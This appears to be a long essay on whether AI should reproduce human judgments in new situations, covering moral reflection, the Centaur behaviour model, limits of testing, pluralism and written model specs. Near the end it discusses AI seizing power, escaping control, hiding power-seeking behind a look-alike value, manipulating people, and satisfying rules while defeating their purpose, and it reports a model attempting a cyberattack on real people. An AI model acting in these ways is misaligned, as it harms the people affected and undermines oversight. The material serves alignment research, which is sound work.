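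The order matters here because the two claims started out equal. If the claim about pigs had started at 4, Maria would have rejected it in either order. Idealization can therefore give a single answer when one side is clearly stronger, but it may not when the sides are nearly balanced.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers, so this can happen to people whose job involves reflection. In 2012, they compared more than 300 philosophers with about 750 other academics and about 1,400 people outside academia, and the order of the cases affected all three groups' judgments about equally. Much as with Maria, the order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

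In a 2015 follow-up, the two researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects of order, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were just as susceptible. Years of ideal reflection might eventually remove these effects even though a pause during a survey did not, but these philosophers had already thought about such cases for much longer than most people ever will.

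Long reflection has not produced agreement on questions like Carlsmith's either. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 48 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 45 percent the view that it is wrong. Philosophers are not ideal reasoners, and many don't specialize in ethics, but anyone who expects everyone to agree after reflection has to explain why the people who have practised it most are so evenly split.

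### People who would rather not reflect

Idealization also seems to assume that people want to question their values. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai argued that moral philosophers and a few others do, but that most people use morality largely to compete for status and hold the values their group rewards. *Reminder: Morality Is Unsolved*, a later post, returns to this problem. An AI could help people who know they are unsure of their values by keeping them safe, giving them resources and letting them work things out. It is much less clear how it should help people who feel no such uncertainty.

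Suppose a man has never doubted his group's moral code and despises people who do. If an AI works out what he would conclude by reflecting in his usual way, he might become a better-informed and more effective enforcer of the code. If the AI first gives him a philosopher's willingness to doubt, he might abandon the code. The second result may be more attractive, but it depends on a trait that the AI's designers added because they admire it. They could defend adding it if he secretly wished to be more open-minded, but he may not.

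Yudkowsky had a related worry that perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He thought this was a real possibility but refused to adjust the starting procedure to exclude it, because programmers who adjust a procedure until they like the answer are no longer consulting humanity.

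### Reasons to expect agreement

People share most of their evolved drives, and nearly all of them want food, safety and company. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible. Yudkowsky's Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either. Reflective people may therefore agree on a great many things to avoid, even if they disagree about what is best.

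Shared starting points give less reason to expect agreement about what to aim for. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares people's moral systems to classifiers that have learned from the same ambiguous examples. One person may judge happiness by quality of life and another by pleasant feelings. Like the two meanings of "dead", these standards lead to different judgments only in unusual cases, such as a person who does nothing but experience constant bliss produced by a machine. By reflecting on what their concepts imply, the two people may discover a disagreement they didn't know they had.

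The strongest hope for convergence is that reflection corrects its own errors. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that an AI trying to help its overseer doesn't need to understand her preferences perfectly, because it will know that she would want it to understand them better. A range of starting points would then lead to the same result, which researchers call a broad basin of attraction. Dai pointed out that the overseer may also be wrong about her own values, such as by giving too much weight to the ideology of her time or refusing to listen to arguments against it. A helpful AI might then faithfully serve her mistaken values. Whether she and the AI would eventually correct the mistakes depends on whether there is also a broad basin around the values she ought to have, and Dai asked how anyone could find out.

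One reply was that the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. Someone with many false moral opinions but a good way of noticing mistakes might gradually drop those opinions, while someone whose way of noticing mistakes is faulty might move further away. This is plausible, but it makes agreement depend on people sharing standards for what counts as a mistake. Maria's two versions lack shared standards, since each regards as true the claim that the other rejects. Dai thinks that people are unlikely to agree on their values without a breakthrough in understanding the right way to reflect. When the question about basins was asked, Dai's generous estimate was that about three people in the world were working full-time on such problems in connection with AI.

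Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, people would have something to converge on as they reflect, and moral facts could correct Anna much as counting stones corrects Smith's addition. About 62 percent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism. C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), collected similar moral teachings from ancient Egypt, Babylon, China and elsewhere, on matters such as murder and duties to parents. The similarity might be due to moral facts, or to the fact that no society lasts long if its members freely kill one another and neglect their families. The teachings also concern familiar situations, where even people with quite different moral systems would tend to agree.

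Moral realism, if true, also weakens the case for a human standard. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI that discovered an objective morality should probably follow it when it conflicts with what humans want, and that such conflicts are likely. Human reflection would then be evidence of the moral facts, to the extent that it is reliable, but an AI with better evidence would have no reason to limit itself to the conclusions people would reach.

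### A result nobody can see

Researchers can tell Alfred the truth about Doggo and observe what he does next, but they can't observe what he would think after a thousand years of study, or what humanity would want if everyone had grown up further together. They can ask people to deliberate for a weekend or a year, but path dependence makes it risky to assume that more time would move their views further in the same direction.

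Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. The judge might catch a disaster such as a world of tortured minds. But Yudkowsky also expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriages in the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists. A horrified judge couldn't tell from the outcome whether the AI had extrapolated badly or had correctly predicted what the judge would accept after enough reflection, because the judge has not done that reflection.

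## Checking a match where no human has yet responded

Yudkowsky's Last Judge had no way to check what people would want after reflection. Researchers can check what people actually do and say by asking or watching them, but not in a situation that nobody has responded to yet. Every test of a humanlike AI therefore uses cases that researchers can put to people, whereas the argument for building one concerns cases where the AI must act before anyone can put them to people. Success on the tested cases is evidence about the others only if the two are alike in some relevant way.

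### Three hundred cases without a mismatch

The most direct test gives new situations to people and an AI at the same time. Suppose researchers have a large collection of invented cases about computer copies of people's minds. They draw 300 at random and put each one to the AI and to a panel of 100 people. They count a mismatch whenever the AI gives an answer that hardly anyone on the panel gives, and they find none. If the AI would mismatch on a share *p* of the whole collection, the chance of finding no mismatch in *n* random cases is

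(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1 percent and *n* = 300, this is about 5 percent, so the researchers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. In general the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million cases and 300 million human answers.

The 1 percent limit on mismatches holds only for cases drawn in the same way from the same collection. If no kind of case is more than *w* times as common in a new setting as it was in the collection, the rate of mismatches there can be up to *w* times as high. The limit becomes 10 percent if *w* is 10, and 100 percent if *w* is 100, which rules nothing out. If the new setting includes a kind of case that the collection leaves out, there is no finite *w*.

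For example, the AI might mishandle every case in which two copies of one person disagree about which of them should survive. If one case in 10,000 is such a dispute, a random sample of 300 cases will contain none of them 97 percent of the time. If the technology then spreads until such disputes make up half of all real cases, an AI with a perfect test score would fail in half of all real cases.

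Researchers can also search deliberately for cases that the AI gets wrong. This is more efficient than random sampling, but they can only search among cases they can think of. They also have to describe each case to the panel, and people's answers to a written description often differ from how they act.

### Centaur

Another approach simulates new experiments by keeping some existing ones out of a model's training, so that they are new to the model although people have already taken part in them. The best-known example is Centaur, a model of human behaviour introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It was built by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Centaur learned to predict each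 person's next choice from the instructions and from what the person had seen and done so far.

Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data, and also tested the model on experiments from outside Psych-101. In one Psych-101 task, people send spaceships to look for treasure, and one test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test added a third option to a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to people's actual choices.

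| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. In one study, people had to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent, and they found the agent harder to predict. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting the people correctly 64 percent of the time and the agent 35 percent.

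These are good results, and they count against the view that people respond unpredictably to each new task. Knowing how people behave with spaceships helps predict how they behave with magic carpets. But switching from spaceships to magic carpets is a small change, and most of the participants came from WEIRD societies. Binz and colleagues could fill in the bottom row of the table only because people had already answered the logic questions.

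### Predicting a choice and making one

A forecaster who always says that tomorrow's weather will be like today's will often be right, but a year of weather produced this way would be the same every day. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they had Centaur make a series of choices based only on its own earlier ones. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Some runs of Centaur never switched to the other option, although Centaur had predicted single choices in the same task better than Llama did.

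Binz and colleagues had run a test of this kind themselves, on a task where people explore more if they have more choices left. Centaur scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. But on the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not adjust to the number of choices left the way people do, so an average score can match even when the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal is missing. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training. An AI that acts in the world has to build on its own earlier actions, so its ability to predict one human choice at a time is weak evidence of how it will behave.

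Centaur may also rely on the wrong cues. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialized models on all four tasks, and Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. This is a little unfair, because the transcripts showed people pressing other keys, which was good evidence that nobody was following the new instruction and that a sensible prediction should not follow it either.

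A broader test supports part of the criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape", predictions fell below chance. So the models use the details of a task, and people's past choices alone are not enough to predict the next ones. But some situations are new mainly in what people are told, such as whether a shock is dangerous, and a model that relies little on instructions could miss the difference.

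Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur also differed considerably from people in more basic ways, in its short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

### Centaur's successors

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, all much smaller than Centaur. On new people in familiar experiments, eight closely comparable models each assigned people's choices a typical probability of 58 to 60 percent. On 18 experiments from outside the collection, the same eight ranged from 36 to 45 percent. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best model that had no psychological training, but only three did on the unfamiliar ones. As with the image classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested on distorted pictures, a good match on familiar cases did not reliably predict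 a good match on unfamiliar ones.

Centaur's creators have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used it to study post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a useful assistant. Models almost always predicted people less well after this stage, and the loss was larger in newer models. A developer who checks a model before post-training therefore can't assume that the assistant will match people equally well. Further training can also help. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to it, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was trained from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

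Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt hardly improved predictions of that person's choices. So even if the reference population is well chosen, describing its members may not be enough to make a model respond as each of them would.

A model can also match a group overall but misjudge its members, or the reverse. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. General-purpose models predicted the average response better but made people look too similar. Models trained on human behaviour preserved more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Training on a wider range of behaviour improved both.

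### Training on the spread of answers

A developer can train a model to reproduce the variety in human answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tried this with a small version of Llama and 1,506 survey questions, mostly about American politics and society. The training rewarded the model for giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

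Part of this gain had little to do with learning people's opinions. Changing a single setting, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers, reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. The rest of the gain suggests that the model had learned something about how opinions are related.

In a further experiment, the model learned from questions on one topic and then answered questions on others. The match improved for all but one pair of topics, and it improved most when the two topics were related. For example, training on politics or COVID helped a great deal with questions about trust in institutions. This is encouraging for new questions that resemble old ones, but less so for questions that don't closely resemble any.

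The training also had side effects. The model trained on surveys did worse on a test of general knowledge. Another version was trained on the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular answers to questions. It did better on general knowledge but broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A developer who checked only how well its answers matched the panel's would have missed these problems.

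Training a model on one value can affect its other values just as unexpectedly. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how they then treated dozens of others. Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). A list of the values a developer has trained into a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle values not on the list.

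### Forecasting a reaction

Researchers can also ask a model to predict how people will react to a future event, then grade the prediction afterward. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues came close to this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when it was trained, so it could not have remembered those results.

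Larger changes are harder to use as tests because they are rare. Researchers could train a model only on text from before July 1978, ask it how Americans would react to the first baby conceived in vitro, and compare its answer with the Gallup poll. But if they found 30 suitable technologies to test this way and the model was right about all of them, its error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent under the sampling formula, even if the next technology were a random draw from the same list.

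An AI that acts on its forecasts also affects which of them can be checked. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, if an AI blocks a technology because it expects people to be appalled, nobody finds out how they would have reacted. If it allows the technology and people are appalled, the correction may come too late.

### Looking inside the model

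If a model reached its answers the way people do, we would have more reason to expect it to agree with them on untested cases. One way to look for this similarity is to show people and models three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such choices from models, covering 1,854 objects. The models appeared to group the objects by features similar to those people use.

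Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found similarly high agreement with brain scans in models without Centaur's training. They argue that neither this agreement nor a good prediction of behaviour shows that a model works as a mind does. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, likewise describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that people and AI agents can be reliably told apart by how they go about a task, even when they perform equally well.

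This dispute matters for unprecedented cases, because two different processes can give the same results in every case researchers have tested and different results in others. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary choices can ignore it.

Even a perfect match in similarity judgments would leave many decisions unsettled. People might agree on how closely a computer copy resembles the original person and still disagree about whether anyone may delete it.

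### Circular tests

Since people can't answer every question a developer might ask, the developer can use a model that predicts human answers. Suppose this model is right in 90 percent of familiar cases, and the developer trains an AI until it always agrees with the model. The AI will get a perfect score while differing from people in a tenth of those cases. In unfamiliar cases, nobody knows how often the model is right, so the AI's agreement with it shows only that the training worked. If the AI and the model learned from the same human writing, they may also share the same mistakes. Using several models as judges doesn't remove this problem if they all learned from similar text.

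Oh and Gobet accept this limit for their own models. They consider the models useful for estimating how predictable people are in experiments like those in Psych-101, but "unvalidated beyond them". *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) shows how to check theories built on simulated answers when human data are available. Centaur replaced the participants in fifty experiments, and the researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. Some of the theories held for people. This check requires human responses, so it can't be used for a situation that no one has been in.

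AI may have influenced the human answers. Suppose 60 percent of people agree with an AI's answer to a new question, and the AI then persuades a quarter of the others. Now 70 percent agree, and the AI looks more humanlike even though its answer hasn't changed.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that short conversations with language models shifted participants' political opinions, and that part of the effect remained a month later. An AI can also make people more alike without arguing for anything. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked Indians and Americans to write about topics from their own cultures. When an AI suggested words, the Indians' writing became more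 like the Americans'.

Researchers can measure the effect of a single conversation by assigning people at random to have it or not. Measuring what years of using AI have done to everyone is much harder, because there may be no comparable group that has avoided it. Answers people gave before AI spread are free of its influence, but they don't cover the new situations. New survey answers may not come from people at all. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed nearly all the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

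### Where feedback arrives

In perception and games, a photograph's label or a player's score can often settle a disagreement between an AI and a person. A developer who can't find out what people would answer can still aim for the correct answer.

Carlsmith notes that researchers never get such feedback in ethics. When they forecast the effects of a new technology, they can at least practise on shorter-term or older forecasts and grade the results. In ethics, they can observe how opinions change and where people come to agree, but that agreement may be mistaken.

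If the standard is purely descriptive, people's later agreement is enough to check a match. Suppose an AI predicted in 2026 that nearly everyone in 2060 would consider deleting a copied mind murder. If they do, the prediction was correct, but their agreement couldn't show whether the AI should have acted on that view in 2026.

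## Targets that need less agreement among people

Several proposals set a lower standard than matching human responses in every situation. They settle some of the choices that the formula for humanlike generalization leaves open, or make those choices matter less. Under such a standard, an AI that has to decide about copied minds in 2026 may not need to know what people will think in 2060.

### Rejecting disastrous actions

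How humanlike an AI has to be depends on what people trust it to do. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay from November 2025, Carlsmith contrasts two kinds of AI. People trust the values of the first, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, so completely that they let it shape the whole future even though it accepts no correction. The second follows instructions safely, meaning it doesn't resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise escape human control.

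Small errors in a sovereign's values could be disastrous. Suppose a planner divides 100 coins between roads, parks and schools. Its objective gives 3 points for each coin spent on roads, 2 for each coin spent on parks, and none for schools, because the programmer forgot them. The plan with the most points spends all 100 coins on roads. A weak planner making only small changes to last year's budget would do little harm, but a powerful one would find that plan. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing long-term outcomes with great power would have this problem, and concludes that developers should not aim to build a sovereign. He adds that even one with perfect values would probably take control away from people.

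To follow instructions safely, an AI mainly has to recognize which actions to reject. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. Image classifiers evidently don't recognize cats quite as people do, because they misclassify altered pictures that would fool nobody. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on unfamiliar pictures. Picking out the cats in a pile of photographs is also less demanding than producing the most catlike picture possible, which could expose every oddity in how the classifier identifies cats. Carlsmith thinks an AI with strange motives could similarly pick out the actions that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions.

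His example of a strange motive is "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour as honesty throughout an AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose that one AI's schmonesty departs from human honesty in 50 out of 1,000 new cases, all of which concern white lies and surprise parties. Another AI departs from honesty in only 5 cases, but in each of them it hides an attempt to seize power. The second AI matches people more closely and is much more dangerous. A better target for safety would be

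M(*B* | *x*) ≤ *q*, for every *x* that the AI will actually meet,

where *B* is the set of actions that nearly everyone would consider disastrous, and *q* is a very small probability.

This target hardly depends on which people we choose as the reference population, because people almost everywhere would object to an AI that killed them or overthrew their government. It also allows for differences between people. Carlsmith imagines Bob and Sally, who agree about honesty in everyday cases but disagree in some far-fetched ones. If we trust Sally in an unusual situation, we don't have enough reason to distrust Bob just because his concept of honesty differs slightly from hers.

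A clear target can still be hard to check. If an AI makes a million decisions a day and *q* is one in a billion, it will cause a disaster about once every three years. Researchers would need about 3 billion random test cases without a failure to confirm a rate that low. They would not need a human panel for each case, since the verdicts would be obvious. But *B* has borderline members too. If an AI copies itself to another data centre during a flood to keep a hospital running, its owners may disagree about whether it has escaped their control.

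Some tasks may not require even this much. In an exchange between two AI safety researchers, one argued that an AI doesn't need to generalize like a human to play Go safely, and probably not to prove theorems either, but expected a well-meaning AI with inhuman concepts to eventually cause a catastrophe by mistake on sufficiently open-ended tasks. The other thought such mistakes would be rare. The main ones they could think of were accidents such as starting a nuclear war, which generalizing like a human does little to prevent.

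### When every situation is extreme

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a powerful AI would stay within the cases where its motives work well. They argue that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because it would have options that no human or AI had before (*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website for their book). They compare this to food, since almost everything people eat today is extreme by the standards of their distant ancestors. If they are right, an AI that misbehaved only in extreme cases would have constant opportunities to misbehave.

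Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to keep the jump small. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to take over, and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real-world work, so that the situations in which it could do harm would look just like the ones in the sample.

This is a sensible plan for situations that are new to the AI but that people understand, because people can grade the sample. It helps less where people don't know how to grade what the AI did. It also takes time, which a company racing a competitor may not want to spend.

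Rules about actions can fail in another way, which Carlsmith calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If the programmer tells the planner never to leave the schools without money, it can give them one coin and spend the other 99 on roads. The more thoroughly a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem, but it would arise even for an AI that understood the rule exactly as people do. He also thinks nobody has shown that slight differences in how an AI understands such rules would usually lead it to seize power rather than just do something odd.

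Carlsmith acknowledges that this leaves a good deal of uncertainty. He calls relying on superhuman AIs with strange motives extremely scary, and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs will help researchers find an alternative.

### Manipulation

The argument from obvious disasters doesn't cover disasters that people have trouble recognizing. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, but people don't have a clear idea of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing certainly does, but an emotional speech may or may not. People get by with a vague idea because parents, teachers and advertisers have only limited power to predict and control how others respond, whereas a highly capable AI would have far more.

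Suppose an AI knows that Anna will give up cake if it mentions her father's heart attack, but will keep eating cake if it quotes only statistics. Both messages are true and relevant. Some people would say that mentioning her father is manipulative, while others would say that leaving him out withholds the fact she most needs to hear.

Asking people may not settle such questions, even when there is time to ask and the case is simple enough to explain. Carlsmith points out that the AI may be able to predict how people's answers will change depending on how it describes the case. Anna might welcome "a reminder about your family's health" but object to "using your father's illness to influence you". In the formula, the AI would be choosing the elicitation conditions *c* knowing the response each would produce.

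For many difficult concepts, Carlsmith suggests first building AIs that avoid the obvious wrongs and then using them to study the harder cases. Decisions about settling other planets, for instance, might be able to wait. But researchers can't postpone the question of manipulation, because the AIs that helped them study it would already be able to manipulate them.

A cruder rule might prevent some manipulation. A developer could require a health assistant to give everyone who asks about sugar the same text, whatever it has learned about them. This would rule out some helpful advice, and someone would still have to write the text. But people who disagree about what counts as manipulation could all check whether the assistant followed the rule.

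### Asking for help

An AI that doesn't know what people would want can ask them or decline to act. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, has built a research programme on this idea. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter. If it later finds a vase there, nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. The robot can find out by asking its owner, but not by getting better at making coffee.

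When the robot asks questions, the reference population is whoever answers, and the conditions for collecting responses are those under which it asks. Nobody has to predict how people would respond to every vase the robot might encounter.

The robot does have to notice that the vase matters. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested this with a video game in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). During training, a coin always lay at the right-hand wall, so the AI couldn't tell whether its goal was to reach the coin or the wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI had to recognize that it might be pursuing the wrong goal. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did poorly. The AI did better with a simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. That rule suits a game in which failure only wastes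 time, but it wouldn't warn a robot that was about to break a vase.

If an AI can tell which cases are unfamiliar, it may be able to ask for help less and less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell present a learning algorithm that can consult a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes. They prove that its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the AI can apply what it learns from one case to similar ones. This is reasonable for vases, but two cases, such as a sleeping patient and a dead one on a ventilator, can be alike in most respects and differ in the one that matters.

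Asking too often also causes problems. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are unfamiliar in a way that matters, and its detector flags 90 percent of those 10 and 5 percent of the rest. The AI would ask about 509 questions a day, only 9 of which would need an answer. At five minutes each, the questions would take about 42 hours, so the owner would have to employ at least five people to answer them. Since more than 98 percent of the questions would be unnecessary, those people might soon start approving everything without reading it.

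The AI could instead stop whenever it is unsure. In a 2025 study, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and two colleagues told AI agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. The agents' average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Quitting is a good precaution when leaving the task undone does no harm. But if a storage company will erase the copy of someone's mind at midnight unless an AI renews the contract, quitting allows the deletion.

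The people an AI asks may also disagree. Suppose the day supervisor thinks deleting a copy is murder, and the night supervisor thinks it is routine maintenance. Whether a copy is deleted will then depend on when the AI asks. Plaut's theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it compares the AI with a mentor, and someone would first have to decide which supervisor counts as the mentor.

One remedy is to have the AI ask five people and act only if they all agree. If the population is split 95 to 5, five people chosen at random will agree about 77 percent of the time. If it is split 60 to 40, they will agree only about 9 percent of the time, so the AI will rarely act. This has the advantage of making the AI more cautious where the human response is less definite, but it also means that the questions people disagree about most will usually be settled by whatever happens when the AI does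 nothing.

### Allowing several answers

Another way to handle disagreement is to stop looking for a single answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to do this. In Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. In steerable pluralism, it responds from the perspective of a group that someone has chosen. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a population do.

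If someone asks whether it is wrong to delete a copied mind, an Overton-pluralistic model explains the main views and leaves the question open. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans about eight models' answers to 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from only 0.35 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means that people of every viewpoint felt represented.

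A better model could presumably come much closer to 1, at least when it only has to talk. An AI that has to act can describe both sides of the argument about the copy, but it can't both keep the copy and delete it. A version of the idea for actions would let the AI do anything that a sizeable share of people would do. In the formula's terms, an action *y* is acceptable in situation *x* if

H(*y* | *x*, G, *c*) ≥ *t*,

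where *t* is the smallest share that counts. Suppose 46 percent of people would keep a dead man's copy running, 30 percent would store it switched off, 20 percent would give it to his family, and 4 percent would delete it. With *t* at 10 percent, the AI may do any of the first three.

This standard tolerates a lot of error. A poll that was wrong by five points on every option would still show the first three above the threshold and deletion below it. The AI also doesn't have to imitate a minority at random, as it would if it matched the spread of responses. But someone has to choose *t*, and the choice matters most where people are most divided. If opinion were split evenly between keeping and deleting the copy, both actions would be acceptable, although half the population might consider one of them murder. If people gave twenty different answers with 5 percent support each, no action would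 be acceptable.

A steerable model avoids this by following one group's answer. One family could tell it to treat the copy as their religion requires, and another could choose differently. This works well for decisions that affect only the people who make them. But if the dead man's widow and brother belong to different religions, the AI needs to know whose instructions to follow. The copy might have a view too, and people also disagree about whether it should get a say.

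Training affects all three kinds of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that post-training can make a language model's spread of answers less like the human one. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al., 2025) describes a further training method that often reversed such effects. It made models easier to steer and their answers more varied, and brought the spread closer to the human one on data they had not trained on. Developers therefore have some hope of reaching whichever of these targets they choose.

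Choosing a target leaves open how to weigh people's interests. Suppose three equally large groups rate two policies out of 10. Keeping every copy forever gets 9, 9 and 1, while keeping each copy for a year gets 6, 6 and 5. The first policy has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7), but the least satisfied group is much better off under the second (5 against 1). The ratings are definite, but people who agree on all of them can still disagree about which policy the AI should adopt.

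### Written principles

A company can avoid some of these choices by writing down how it wants its AI to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public guidance for its models. The guidance now rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open about what the models do, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

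OpenAI's Model Spec deals with disagreement mainly by giving some people's instructions priority over others'. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a developer wants a tutoring program to discuss only mathematics and a student asks it for dating advice, the program follows the developer, whether or not most people would do the same.

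The ranking is less useful when the instructions are clear but their moral significance isn't. Suppose a woman asks an AI to clear out her late uncle's online accounts, and it finds a copy of his mind in one of them. Faithfulness to her intent might favour deleting the copy, since she asked for everything to go, or it might not, since she may not know the copy exists. Harm minimization favours keeping the copy if deletion can harm it. Care, in the Spec's sense, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, but people disagree about whether a copy is someone who can be affected. The AI could ask her what she wants, but her answer wouldn't settle whether deletion can harm the copy or whether the copy is someone.

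Examples can narrow the range of readings, but only if they are hard enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A record of agreement about corpses has the same weakness, because it fits both the brain and the heart reading of "dead". A model would learn more about the relative weight of faithfulness and care from one example in which they clearly conflicted than from ten in which they agreed.

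Written principles have an advantage over a survey because someone has the authority to revise them. If OpenAI's models handled copied minds badly, the company could add a rule, much as football authorities banned the flying wedge. The rule would be definite even if the public remained divided, but it would be OpenAI's rule, and calling it the human response would be misleading.

Even a clear rule works only if the AI follows it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. In a more serious case in July 2026, an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people outside a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated replays the model often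 attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A more precise account of what humans would do could not have corrected this, because the model could already give the right answer.
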